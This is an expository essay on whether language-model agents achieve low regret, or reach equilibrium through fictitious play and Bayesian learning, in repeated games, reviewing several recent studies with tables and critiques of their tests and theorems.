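A network that stops training after self-play no longer learns. If its exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game is zero, it earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, including those it never met in training. But it can't respond to an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, a frozen equilibrium policy for rock-paper-scissors has a regret of 1 per round, however long the game lasts.

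Few trained policies come close to zero exploitability in complicated games. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained independently of each other can overfit to their training partners and do worse with others. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) finds that starting self-play from positions in stored games speeds up learning but can shift the equilibrium the agents learn, and offers a way to reduce this shift.

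*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly tests policies trained with policy-space response oracles for the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing each policy and training a new opponent to beat it. The new opponents beat policies for one side of the screen 97 percent of the time and policies for the other side 88 percent of the time. Most policies from two-player training were still harder to beat than one trained only as a single player.

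## Do language models show low regret when shown past rounds?

A large language model can adapt to a game without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. A program writes the past rounds into the prompt, the model produces its next move, and the program adds the result to the next prompt. This history serves as the learner's sample, but it is usually the whole record rather than a random half, so any randomness has to come from the model's output. If the program always takes the model's most likely answer, the learning rule is deterministic and therefore not Hannan consistent. The program can randomize the moves by sampling the model's answer, or by asking for probabilities and drawing the move itself.

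### A first measurement

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models, all since superseded. In each round, they showed the model each action's loss in every past round and asked it to give a probability for each action. They told the model to use the history but not how, and didn't mention regret. Losses ranged from 0 to 10. Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a straight line or a sine wave.

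On most of these sequences, the models' regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than exponential weights or follow-the-perturbed-leader. When the models explained their choices, they tended to compare totals or averages and to spread probability across actions.

The researchers also had models play each other. They used six well-known types of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 random games with three or four players. Each model learned what its own actions would have earned against the others' strategies, but never saw the payoff table. Regret again looked sublinear in most cases. (In the prisoner's dilemma, that means the model mostly defected.)

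Resending the whole history every round makes the total amount of text grow with the square of the number of rounds. For games of 500 rounds, the researchers therefore gave GPT-4o only each action's total loss so far. The table shows their estimates of β, where regret grows like $t^{\beta}$.

| Losses | GPT-4o | Exponential weights | Perturbed leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
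| Gaussian random | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

An exponent of 0.85 is only just below 1, so average regret falls by only 10 percent each time the number of rounds doubles. Halving it takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about six times as many for an exponent of 0.60.

### What 500 rounds can show

Hannan consistency is defined for infinitely long play against every opponent, but an experiment can only cover a finite number of rounds against a few opponents. Park and colleagues knew of no established way to test for sublinear regret in finite data, so they proposed two tests.

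Their trend test counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, like coin flips, about 270 falls in 500 rounds would be enough to reject chance at the usual 5 percent level. But successive averages are not independent, and the test ignores the size of each change. Suppose total regret jumps by 10 points every tenth round and stays level in between. Average regret then falls in nine rounds out of ten and passes the test, even though it settles near 1.

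The other test fits a straight line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the round number. The slope estimates β, and a slope below 1 counts as evidence of low regret. The researchers also report a p-value for the slope. If they computed it in the usual way, it tests whether the slope differs from 0, not whether it is below 1. For GPT-4o on the linear trend, the p-value is 0.5, so the slope of 0.83 in the table is little evidence of low regret.

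A learner can pass both tests and still have linear regret. Suppose, in an example not from the literature, that its regret after $t$ rounds is $\sqrt t+0.1t$. Its average regret falls in every round, and the fitted slope over 500 rounds is about 0.73, lower than GPT-4o's on random losses. But its average regret never falls below 0.1 per round.

The theory of bounded recall shows that a model whose context holds a fixed number of rounds cannot be Hannan consistent. Running totals avoid this limit because they take up hardly more room as the game gets longer. Experiments can measure regret over game lengths that matter in practice and compare it with a guarantee. With two actions and losses from 0 to 10, exponential weights has an expected average regret of at most 0.74 after 500 rounds, whatever the sequence. A model that reliably exceeds this on even one sequence has higher worst-case regret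 than exponential weights.

### Sequences that defeat the models

GPT-4 recognised and predicted the alternation in the half-point sequence that makes fictitious play fail. Park and colleagues then tried a sequence of 500 rounds that alternates for a while and afterwards always penalises the same action. GPT-4 had negative regret, lower than that of either standard rule, when it was given the full list of past losses. With only the totals, it had far more regret than both rules, because totals don't show the order of the rounds and the model could no longer detect the pattern.

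GPT-4 therefore succeeded on these sequences by predicting them, and it did not succeed on a less predictable one. In each round t of the new sequence, one action loses a random amount between 9 and 10 and the other loses 25/t (capped at 10), with the actions swapping roles every round. A learner who ignored the history and chose by coin flip would have almost no regret, because after the opening rounds always playing one action loses about as much in total as always playing the other. Yet over 20 runs with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither test could reject linear regret.

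A model that strongly favours one action in each round can't keep its regret low on an adaptive sequence, in which the action it has just made more likely loses 10 and the other loses nothing. Arithmetic shows this without much need for a statistical test. The two actions' losses add up to 10 in each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. A model that puts 70 percent on its preferred action has an expected loss of 7, so its regret averages at least 2 per round for as long as it does this. To keep regret low, it has to stay close to even odds and shift only slowly towards the action that has lost less.

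### How the history is presented

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, varied the form of the history shown to agents. Eighteen GPT-4o agents chose routes through a small road network in each of 40 rounds, and a route's payoff fell as more agents used it. The history covered either the agent's own routes or everyone's, reported either payoffs or regrets, and came as either a full chat transcript or a summary, which made eight forms in all.

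In the first network, two routes are equally good, and in equilibrium nine agents take each. With summaries, about 40 percent of the agents were on the less crowded route in an average round, compared with about 15 percent with full transcripts. Regret was four to five times lower with summaries. The researchers suspect that agents given a transcript often reasoned only from the latest round. If all the agents do that, they can all switch to the route that was empty in that round.

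The second network adds a bridge that lets agents combine parts of both routes. Taking the bridge is never worse than the alternatives, so in equilibrium all 18 agents use it. The table shows the average number of agents that used it.

| What the history shows | Full transcript | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's routes, own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own routes, own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes, own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
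| Own routes, own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8, and exponential weights 13.9. The comparison with exponential weights says little about low-regret rules in general. When everyone else takes the bridge, it saves an agent 30 points, which the researchers' rescaling turns into 0.075 per round, and a rule with their learning rate needs dozens of rounds to act on so small a difference. (Low regret also makes everybody worse off here. With the bridge, each trip costs 360 in equilibrium, and without it 300.)

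Regrets helped partly because they contain more information than payoffs. An agent told only its payoff doesn't know how it would have done on another route, but an agent told that its regret was zero knows that no other route would have been better. Goodyear and colleagues measured regret against the best route in each separate round, which is a form of dynamic regret. External regret can't be higher than this, but it may be much lower.

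Summaries seem to help in Goodyear's study and to hurt in the one by Park's group, but the two studies used different kinds of summary. Goodyear's summaries list every round and leave out only the model's own earlier replies. The summaries that hurt GPT-4 reduced the whole record to one total per action. Both results would make sense if models do best with a complete but compact list of rounds, though neither study compared such a list with both the totals and a full record that includes the model's replies.

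### Why a model might resemble a perturbed leader

Park and colleagues suggest why training on text could produce low regret. Suppose a training text records how often a person clicked on each of three films, then gives that person's favourite from a survey. The clicks are a noisy sign of the person's taste, which the survey answer reflects directly. A model trained to predict the answer does best by assigning each film the probability that it is the favourite, given the clicks.

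Now replace tastes with losses. Each action has a true loss, and the record contains t noisy observations of it, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Once the record is long enough to outweigh any prior beliefs, the true loss is distributed around the average of the observations with a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt t$. Choosing each action with the probability that it is best amounts to drawing a loss for each action from these distributions and picking the smallest. Multiplying everything by t doesn't change which is smallest, so the model picks the action that minimises

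$$\text{total recorded loss}+\text{noise of standard deviation } s\sqrt t.$$

Training produces a follow-the-perturbed-leader rule, with noise that grows at the rate Hannan chose. This rule has low regret against arbitrary sequences, even when all the training data comes from stable situations.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn these probabilities exactly, and that the answers in its training texts reflect the truth behind the record. The second assumption matters because a model trained on texts that simply named the film with the most clicks would learn to follow the leader, with no randomness. GPT-4's developers have not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether this assumption holds. The researchers instead fitted the noise levels to GPT-4's choices. The fitted rule predicted GPT-4's regret well on the ordinary sequences, but not on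 those where it failed.

### Good predictions are not enough

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that predicts the opponent's next move. If the predictions are accurate, best-responding to them gives no expected regret. But a best response is deterministic, so for any prediction model there is a game and a sequence of moves that cause lasting regret.

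Randomizing the response solves this for some models. If the model predicts each move with roughly its past frequency, the result is essentially smooth fictitious play with β = √T, which has low regret. A model that always predicts the same bias still fails with this amount of randomness, because the opponent can do the opposite.

Mohri and colleagues show how to repair any such model if it has access to the whole history. The repaired model calculates how much regret its original predictions would have caused so far. If that regret clearly exceeds the frequency-based model's, it switches permanently to the frequency-based model's predictions. When the sequence comes from the distribution the model was trained on, large regret is very unlikely, so the repair almost never changes a prediction. Four extra transformer layers are enough to approximate the repair.

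A limited context can make the repair impossible. Two sources may produce the same short stretches of play but continue them in opposite ways, and a model whose context holds only a short stretch can't distinguish them. In the matching game, with a context half as long as the game, there is a model for which every attempted repair either changes its distribution noticeably or leaves an average regret above 1/24 on some sequence. With m extra rounds of context, the repaired model's regret is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

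The researchers trained small transformers on 1,024-bit sequences in which 1s had probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. A transformer trained on a repaired version of this data had vanishing regret on all eight test distributions. On the original training distribution, it kept the original transformer's average regret of about −0.16, which a learner gets by switching its prediction from 0 to 1 halfway through. All the test sequences were drawn at random, independently of the model's choices, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn the repair but doesn't show whether the repair withstands an adversary.

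### Training on regret directly

The other approach is to train the model to minimise its regret directly. Ideally, the training loss would be the regret on the model's worst sequence, but that sequence is hard to find. Park and colleagues instead draw N random sequences and average their regrets, giving more weight to higher ones. If three sequences have regrets of 10, 20 and 40, weighting each by its own regret gives an average of 30, and weighting by the cube of regret gives 37. With more sequences and higher powers, the average approaches the worst-case regret.

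They prove that, in this limit and with enough training data, the model's worst-case regret comes close to the lowest that any setting of its parameters can achieve. The proof assumes that training finds the best setting. It does not establish whether the lowest achievable regret is small, which depends on the architecture.

Even one layer of attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of a text, has the capacity. In its linear form, the layer transforms each past loss vector and adds up the results. If the transformation just multiplies by −k, the output is −k times each action's total loss $L(a)$. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives

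$$p(a)\propto e^{-kL(a)},$$

which is exponential weights.

Proving that training produces such a rule is harder. The 2024 theorem shows that every optimal setting of the layer gives a follow-the-regularized-leader rule, but it covers choices of a point in a ball, not probabilities over actions. Park and Ozdaglar (2026) treat probabilities in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*. They prove that, for random Gaussian losses, exponential weights with k of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, is a stationary point of the training loss. Training stops if it reaches this point, because the gradient there is zero, but the theorem doesn't show that training reaches it or that no better setting exists. They also design a loss for swap regret, with a stationary point that reproduces the Blum–Mansour method using one attention head per action.

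In the 2024 experiments, small transformers trained to minimize regret did as well as exponential weights on random losses and on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed to keep its regret low. GPT-4 still had lower regret than the transformers in repeated games.

### Fine-tuning language models

A language model's answers are text, so it is hard to train the model on regret through gradients. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the model play each training scenario several times, keep the runs with the lowest regret, and fine-tune the model on those runs, including the reasoning it wrote. They then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

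Luck in one scenario doesn't carry over to the next, so a model trained on the best runs in hindsight from many scenarios can learn only how past rounds predict the eventual winner. In a simplified setting with one attention layer, the researchers prove that imitating the best choice in hindsight produces a follow-the-regularized-leader rule.

The table gives total regret on uniform random payoffs, in games longer than those used for training.

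| Learner | Rounds | Average regret | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9b, before | 50 | 28.5 | 227 |
| Gemma-2-9b, after | 50 | 12.1 | 122 |
| Follow the regularized leader | 50 | 38.9 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini, before | 25 | 22.3 | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini, after | 25 | 17.1 | 40 |
| Follow the regularized leader | 25 | 24.2 | 39 |

Both models had lower average regret than the standard rule. But Hannan consistency has to hold against every opponent, so the last column matters more, and there the fine-tuned Gemma still did more than twice as badly as the standard rule. Its average on Gaussian payoffs barely changed, from 20.6 to 20.5.

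With bandit feedback, a model also has to explore. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that language models tend to settle too early on an action that looks good and often fail to act on what they know. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on 50-step problems had about as little regret over 300 steps as classical bandit algorithms. The trained models' worst cases varied more when the type of reward changed.

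Park, Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence for bandits than for full feedback. Fine-tuning lowered the growth exponent of Qwen3-8B's regret from 0.69 to 0.59 over 100 rounds, but a test comparing final regret before and after fine-tuning gave a p-value of 0.28, so chance could explain the difference.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 500-round tests on the strongest models of 2026. Park and Ozdaglar wrote in July 2026 that regret minimisation remains unsolved for current language models, but the studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025.

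More recent models use the record better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes tests of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in repeated games. In games with two actions each, GPT-5.4 mini earned as much as a player who best-responds, while the open-weight models failed to pick the actions with the highest payoffs. The two models that reasoned before answering also lost accuracy more slowly as tasks required more inference steps.

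The tests of how well models infer an opponent's type included opponents with a fixed strategy. Fictitious play also does well against such opponents, so a model's success against them is not evidence of low regret against an opponent who reacts. The adaptive sequence would be an easy test to run on the new models. It needs only two actions, and the average probability that a model assigns to its preferred action gives a lower bound on its regret.

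## Do language-model agents built on fictitious play inherit its guarantee?

A developer can write a program that follows a known learning rule, rather than leaving a language model to work out how to use past rounds. The program calls the model only for steps that ordinary code can't do, such as predicting how somebody will answer a message. Several agents from 2026 use fictitious play as the learning rule. Plain fictitious play isn't Hannan consistent, so even an agent that followed it perfectly would inherit only the guarantee in Robinson's theorem, which covers zero-sum games. Adding noise that shrinks at the right rate makes fictitious play Hannan consistent, and the designers of one of these agents start from a proof of that.

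### A negotiating agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, built an agent for repeated negotiations between the same two parties. In one game, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargain over a price for up to ten turns. Neither knows the other's limit. Each earns the difference between the price and its own limit, and both earn nothing if they don't agree. In the other game, the parties trade two resources that they value differently.

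The researchers first checked whether a model improves without help. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, with the earlier negotiations in their prompts and an instruction to learn from them. Across 49 pairings of negotiating styles, such as "cunning", "desperate" and "fair", the agent mostly earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. Flat earnings alone don't show regret, since an agent that already does as well as any fixed style has none. But the gains from the new design show that the agent could have earned more.

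Before each of its turns, the redesigned agent

1. brainstorms five strategies and writes a candidate message for each;
2. gives a second model the record of past negotiations and asks it to summarise the opponent's habits and play the opponent's part;
3. simulates the rest of the negotiation after each candidate message;
4. sends the message with the highest simulated payoff.

Liu and colleagues present the imitation as the belief of fictitious play, and the search over candidates as its best response.

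### What the regret theorem covers

Their theorem concerns a game with a small number of actions. The learner computes the exact frequencies of the opponent's past moves, adds Gaussian noise of order 1/√t to each action's average payoff, and picks the action with the highest result. Its expected regret over T rounds with N actions is at most of order √(T ln N). Noise of order 1/√t in an average is equivalent to noise of order √t in a total, which is the rate Hannan chose, so this is the perturbed-leader rule again.

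| | Theorem | Negotiating agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Opponent's moves, which determine what every action would have earned | Opponent's replies to the messages actually sent |
| Belief | Exact frequencies | A model's imitation |
| Response | Best of all actions | Best of five candidates |
| Noise | Gaussian, shrinking like 1/√t | Whatever randomness the models' outputs contain |

The difference in the record seems the hardest to repair. In a negotiation, a "move" in the theorem's sense is the opponent's whole strategy, including its replies to messages that nobody sent. If the seller never asked for 60, the record doesn't show whether the buyer would have paid it, so the imitating model has to guess. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to assume the best outcome for the agent when the model is uncertain. This optimism encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from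 the refusals, but it doesn't serve the purpose of the theorem's noise, which is to make the agent unpredictable.

The researchers dropped the added noise because they found that the models' outputs were already random enough. They tested this against particular opponents, but the theorem guarantees low regret against every opponent. Some of the opponents in the tests used the same method as the agent, imitating it and choosing the messages with the highest payoff against the imitation. If one candidate wins nearly every simulation, the agent is in effect using plain fictitious play. If the randomness stays large as the record grows, the agent can at best achieve the weaker ε-version of Hannan consistency.

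The number of possible messages is huge, but it affects the bound only through its logarithm. With 10²⁰⁰ possible messages (50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000), a bound of 2√((ln N)/T) would become informative after about 1,800 negotiations. This calculation is not from the paper, and it ignores the other gaps in the table.

Another of the paper's theorems bounds the payoff lost to errors in the imitation. Liu and colleagues state that if the predicted probabilities on each of the opponent's turns are off by at most some amount in every possible situation, an exact best response to the imitation loses at most the sum of these amounts. I think the bound should be twice that sum. Suppose the buyer accepts offer A with probability 0.55 and offer B with probability 0.45, while the model puts both at 0.5. Each prediction is off by 0.05, but an agent that picks B loses 0.10. With five opponent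 turns and an error of 0.05 on each, the doubled bound allows a loss of half the maximum payoff. The theorem covers a single negotiation and does not bound regret over many.

A developer can get a real but more modest guarantee by treating each negotiating style as an action and choosing among them with Exp3, the bandit rule described earlier. With seven styles, payoffs between 0 and 1, and opponent strategies fixed in advance, Exp3's bound becomes informative at about 95 negotiations and falls below 0.1 after about 9,400. The guarantee is relative only to those seven styles.

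### How well the agent does

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in two roles in each game. It had the highest average gain over the plain model of the methods compared in 11 of the 12 cases, although some leads were far smaller than the error margins. Letting the model think for longer sometimes lowered its payoff. The agent also outperformed opponents that used three earlier methods for adapting to past games.

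As negotiations accumulated, the simulations agreed more often with the real opponent about which candidate message was best. With Gemini, using four candidates took about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model, and using ten took about 29 times as many for almost the same gain.

These results show higher payoffs but don't establish low regret. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) test the belief step harder in *Beyond Successful Play*. They had models play the matching game against programs that adapt to them, and because they wrote the programs, they knew the exact probability of each move. When they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best action in 96 percent of 54 decisions, up from 67 percent. Asking the model to write down its own estimate of those beliefs first didn't reliably improve its predictions. So GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, was much better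 at using a correct belief than at forming one.

Separating prediction from response can also make an agent play worse. Xie and colleagues asked models to predict the opponent's move and name a best reply before making a final choice. With these added steps, GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per 50-round match as the player who wants to mismatch but showed no clear change in the other role. Qwen2.5-32B, however, lost about 27 to 32 points per match against a simple opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one.

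### Answering a summary of past policies

Fictitious play can also be used to plan before a game starts. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each party a plain-language policy that covers choices such as when to bluff or how much to bid. In each of four rounds, the model summarises every party's past policies, then writes each party a new policy that responds to the summaries of the other parties' policies. Each party's final policy is a summary of its own policies.

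The researchers tested this in 13 games and negotiations, using Qwen3.5-35B. Against rival methods, the fictitious play policies had an average payoff of 0.533, barely above the 0.527 of a method that prompts the model to reason about what others are thinking. The advantage was larger when another model had ten rounds to rewrite its own policy to beat the frozen one. In the worst round, the fictitious play policy averaged 0.421, compared with 0.369 for the same rival method. Responding only to the latest policies lowered fictitious play's average payoff to 0.491 and its worst-round average to 0.374, so the summaries helped.

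The repeated prisoner's dilemma was an exception. There, responding to only the latest policy scored 0.469 in the worst round, and responding to the summary scored 0.125. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to defection dominating cooperation, which leads the version without summaries to settle quickly on defecting. But a dominant action is also the best response to a mixture, so dominance can't explain the gap by itself. A more likely cause is that the final summary still contains cooperative policies from the early rounds.

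No theorem covers a model's summary or its written reply to one. Even exact fictitious play would need more than four rounds to get close to equilibrium. If both players start with Rock in rock-paper-scissors, then after four exact updates a best-responding opponent can still win between 0.2 and 0.4 points per game against the average policy, depending on how ties between best responses are broken. Shen and colleagues leave open how fast their method converges and which equilibrium it selects. Hannan consistency isn't relevant here, because the final policy doesn't learn during play.

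### Testing changes against past opponents

*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to sampled fictitious play. Each agent follows a short list of written rules, and a model proposes four edits to the list in each generation. The program compares each edited list with the current one in 64 pairs of simulated games. In each pair, both lists face the same random events and the same opponents, drawn from the last eight generations. The agent adopts an edit only if it raises the average payoff by at least 0.005.

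In an auction with four bidders whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is to bid three quarters of one's value. After 15 generations, the average distance from equilibrium was 0.057 for agents whose rule edits were tested and 0.133 for agents that revised their rules after every generation without a test. In a market where four firms choose how much to produce, the distances were 0.065 and 0.077, respectively. The four agents with tested edits together accepted fewer than one edit per generation, while the four without tests accepted about four.

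Zhang and colleagues prove a much narrower result, that the estimated gain from a given edit is correct on average over the opponents in the sample. This no longer holds for the edit that the agent adopts, because choosing edits with high estimates favours those that were overestimated by chance. They describe their results as alignment with equilibrium over a limited period and don't claim convergence.

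Several features of the design rule out Hannan consistency. The agents sample from a fixed window, and they act without randomness because the model always gives its most likely answer. The threshold of 0.005 also favours the current rules, like the bias towards the current action that let an opponent win nearly every round of the matching game. A threshold makes sense when most edits are noise, as they may be here, but it would make the agent easier for an opponent to predict. The method also needs copies of the opponents' past rules, which competitors in a real auction would be unlikely to share.

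### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In another economic theory of learning in repeated games, players hold beliefs about each other's whole strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players update these beliefs by Bayes's rule and best-respond to them, play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means roughly that the beliefs give the true course of play some weight from the start.

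*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the theory to language-model agents, which rarely compute exact best responses. Kang's agent draws one opponent strategy at random from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected loss relative to an exact best response is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, this bound is 0.18. The loss disappears as the agent becomes certain, but so does the randomness in its play, whereas sampled fictitious play stays unpredictable whenever the record of past play is nearly balanced.

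Kang proves that, with probability one, play eventually comes and stays as close as desired to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. For agents that sample strategies in this way, the result needs these conditions:

- Each agent chooses from a finite menu of possible opponent strategies that includes the one its opponent really uses.
- The record eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would change the agent's best response.
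- All players learn in this way and carry out the plans they select.
- The game is outside a class called MM\*.

A game is in the excluded class, MM\*, if every player's announcement payoff is less than the player's minmax payoff. The announcement payoff is the most a player can get by announcing a single action, if the others best-respond in the way that is worst for that player. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who best-responds to them. In the matching game with an opponent who wants to mismatch, either player gets 0 by announcing an action, but neither can be held below 1/2. The theorem therefore excludes this game, and it excludes rock-paper-scissors for the same reason. A Hannan consistent learner's guaranteed minimum is most useful in these games.

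### The five-game test

Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game of price promotions between rivals, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor quality. Kang ran each game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time, and scored rounds 190 to 200.

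Nearly every method ended in some equilibrium. The sampling agent and a simpler agent that predicts the next move and responds to it did so in every game. The plain model, with its reasoning switched off, failed only in the game about quality. Reaching some equilibrium is a lenient test, because in four of the games two of the four outcomes count as a success, so players flipping coins would succeed half the time.

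Reaching a particular cooperative equilibrium was much harder. Kang described one to the agents, including how to punish a player who departs from it, and told them to expect the other player to follow it. The table shows how often play matched this plan. When the agents knew the payoffs, the two simpler methods scored 0 in every game.

| Game | Sampling agent, payoffs known | Sampling agent, payoffs learned during play | Better of the two simpler methods, payoffs learned during play |
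| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | 100% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% |
| Buyer and seller | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% |

The model can evidently carry out a long-term plan when a program makes it consider the future. But the experiment supplied the grain of truth, because both players were copies of the same agent, used the same set of strategies, and had a strong hint about which one to expect. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about what happens when an agent meets an opponent whose strategy is outside that set.

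### Nachbar's objection

The economist John Nachbar argued in papers of 1997 and 2005 that learning and best-responding can be incompatible. The matching game is a simple example. Suppose both players learn to predict each other's next move with certainty, and both best-respond. The learner then picks the same side as the opponent, and the opponent picks the opposite side from the learner. These can't both happen in the same round, so at least one player must be predicting or responding badly. More generally, Nachbar's results show that beliefs broad enough to cover a rich set of strategies tend to produce best responses outside that set.

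Kang's reply draws on work by Thomas Norman (2022). The contradiction arises if players must predict and respond well after every possible history, including those that never occur. Norman requires this only along the path that play actually takes, which removes the contradiction in many games. The contradiction remains in MM\* games, so Kang excludes them.

The reply works for prediction, but an agent that wants to best-respond also has to know what would happen if it deviated from the current pattern of play. While two players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the record fits an opponent who always cooperates just as well as one who would punish a single defection forever. The best response is to defect against the first opponent and to keep cooperating with the second. An agent that samples the always-cooperate strategy will defect, and only then learn whether its opponent punishes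 defection forever. Kang avoids this problem by assuming that the record rules out the wrong strategies, and the menus in Kang's analysis are short lists chosen so that each wrong strategy eventually makes a false prediction.

### Can beliefs cover an opponent in training?

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use the term "policy drift" for the problem that logged moves come from changing policies. They propose letting agents read each other's source code instead of inferring policies from the log. Kang argues that drift doesn't rule out learning from beliefs. If an opponent's starting beliefs and its rules for updating them and choosing moves are fixed at the outset, then it follows a single strategy that turns each history into a choice, even though its moves change.

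This is correct, and it is the same step as treating a whole training process as a single strategy when measuring policy regret. But the agent's menu must then contain that training process, including its starting weights, data and update schedule. A list of familiar strategies such as tit-for-tat won't contain it. If the developer also trains the model on other customers' games or changes the training method halfway through, the agent's beliefs must have allowed for that too.

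A learner that uses Bayes's rule can fail to be Hannan consistent even when one of the possibilities it considers is close to the truth. Suppose an opponent in the matching game plays Left at random in 60 percent of rounds, and the learner considers only two possibilities, 50 percent and 70 percent. (This example is not from the literature.) In the long run, Bayes's rule settles on 50 percent, which fits the record slightly better, so the learner treats both sides as equally good. If it breaks ties in favour of Right, it averages 0.4 per round, while Left would average 0.6. Sampled fictitious play would soon play Left almost every time.

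One solution is to make the beliefs extremely broad. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. A training process that runs on a computer and depends only on the game's history is a computable strategy, so these beliefs give it some weight. Players with such beliefs approach equilibrium in known repeated games, and the equilibrium may be mixed. The construction uses a "reflective oracle" to avoid the usual contradictions. Programs can query this device about what programs will do, including programs that query the oracle themselves.

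However, the strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate the right answer ever more closely but can never determine how close it is. Broad beliefs can also take a very long time to become accurate. By a standard result, the total expected error of Bayesian predictions, measured as relative entropy, is at most ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the truth. For a menu of ten equally likely strategies, this bound is 2.3. If the weight halves with every bit of the opponent's program, the bound for a one-gigabyte program is about 5.5 billion. The agent may learn much faster if a shorter program would predict the same moves, but a bound this large guarantees little in games of realistic length.

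### With and without beliefs

A Hannan consistent learner compares its own actions with each other, so it doesn't need a list of strategies the opponent might be using. Its guarantee holds even if the opponent follows no describable strategy and no other player learns sensibly. Kang's agent does rely on such a list. If an opponent departs from every strategy on it, the theorem no longer applies, and Bayes's rule may fail because every listed strategy has been ruled out.

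When its conditions hold, however, the Bayesian approach can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas low external regret rules it out. Kang's agents cooperated because they considered how the other player would react to a defection. But convergence to equilibrium doesn't ensure a good result, since permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang's agents reached the cooperative equilibrium after a prompt told them which one to expect.
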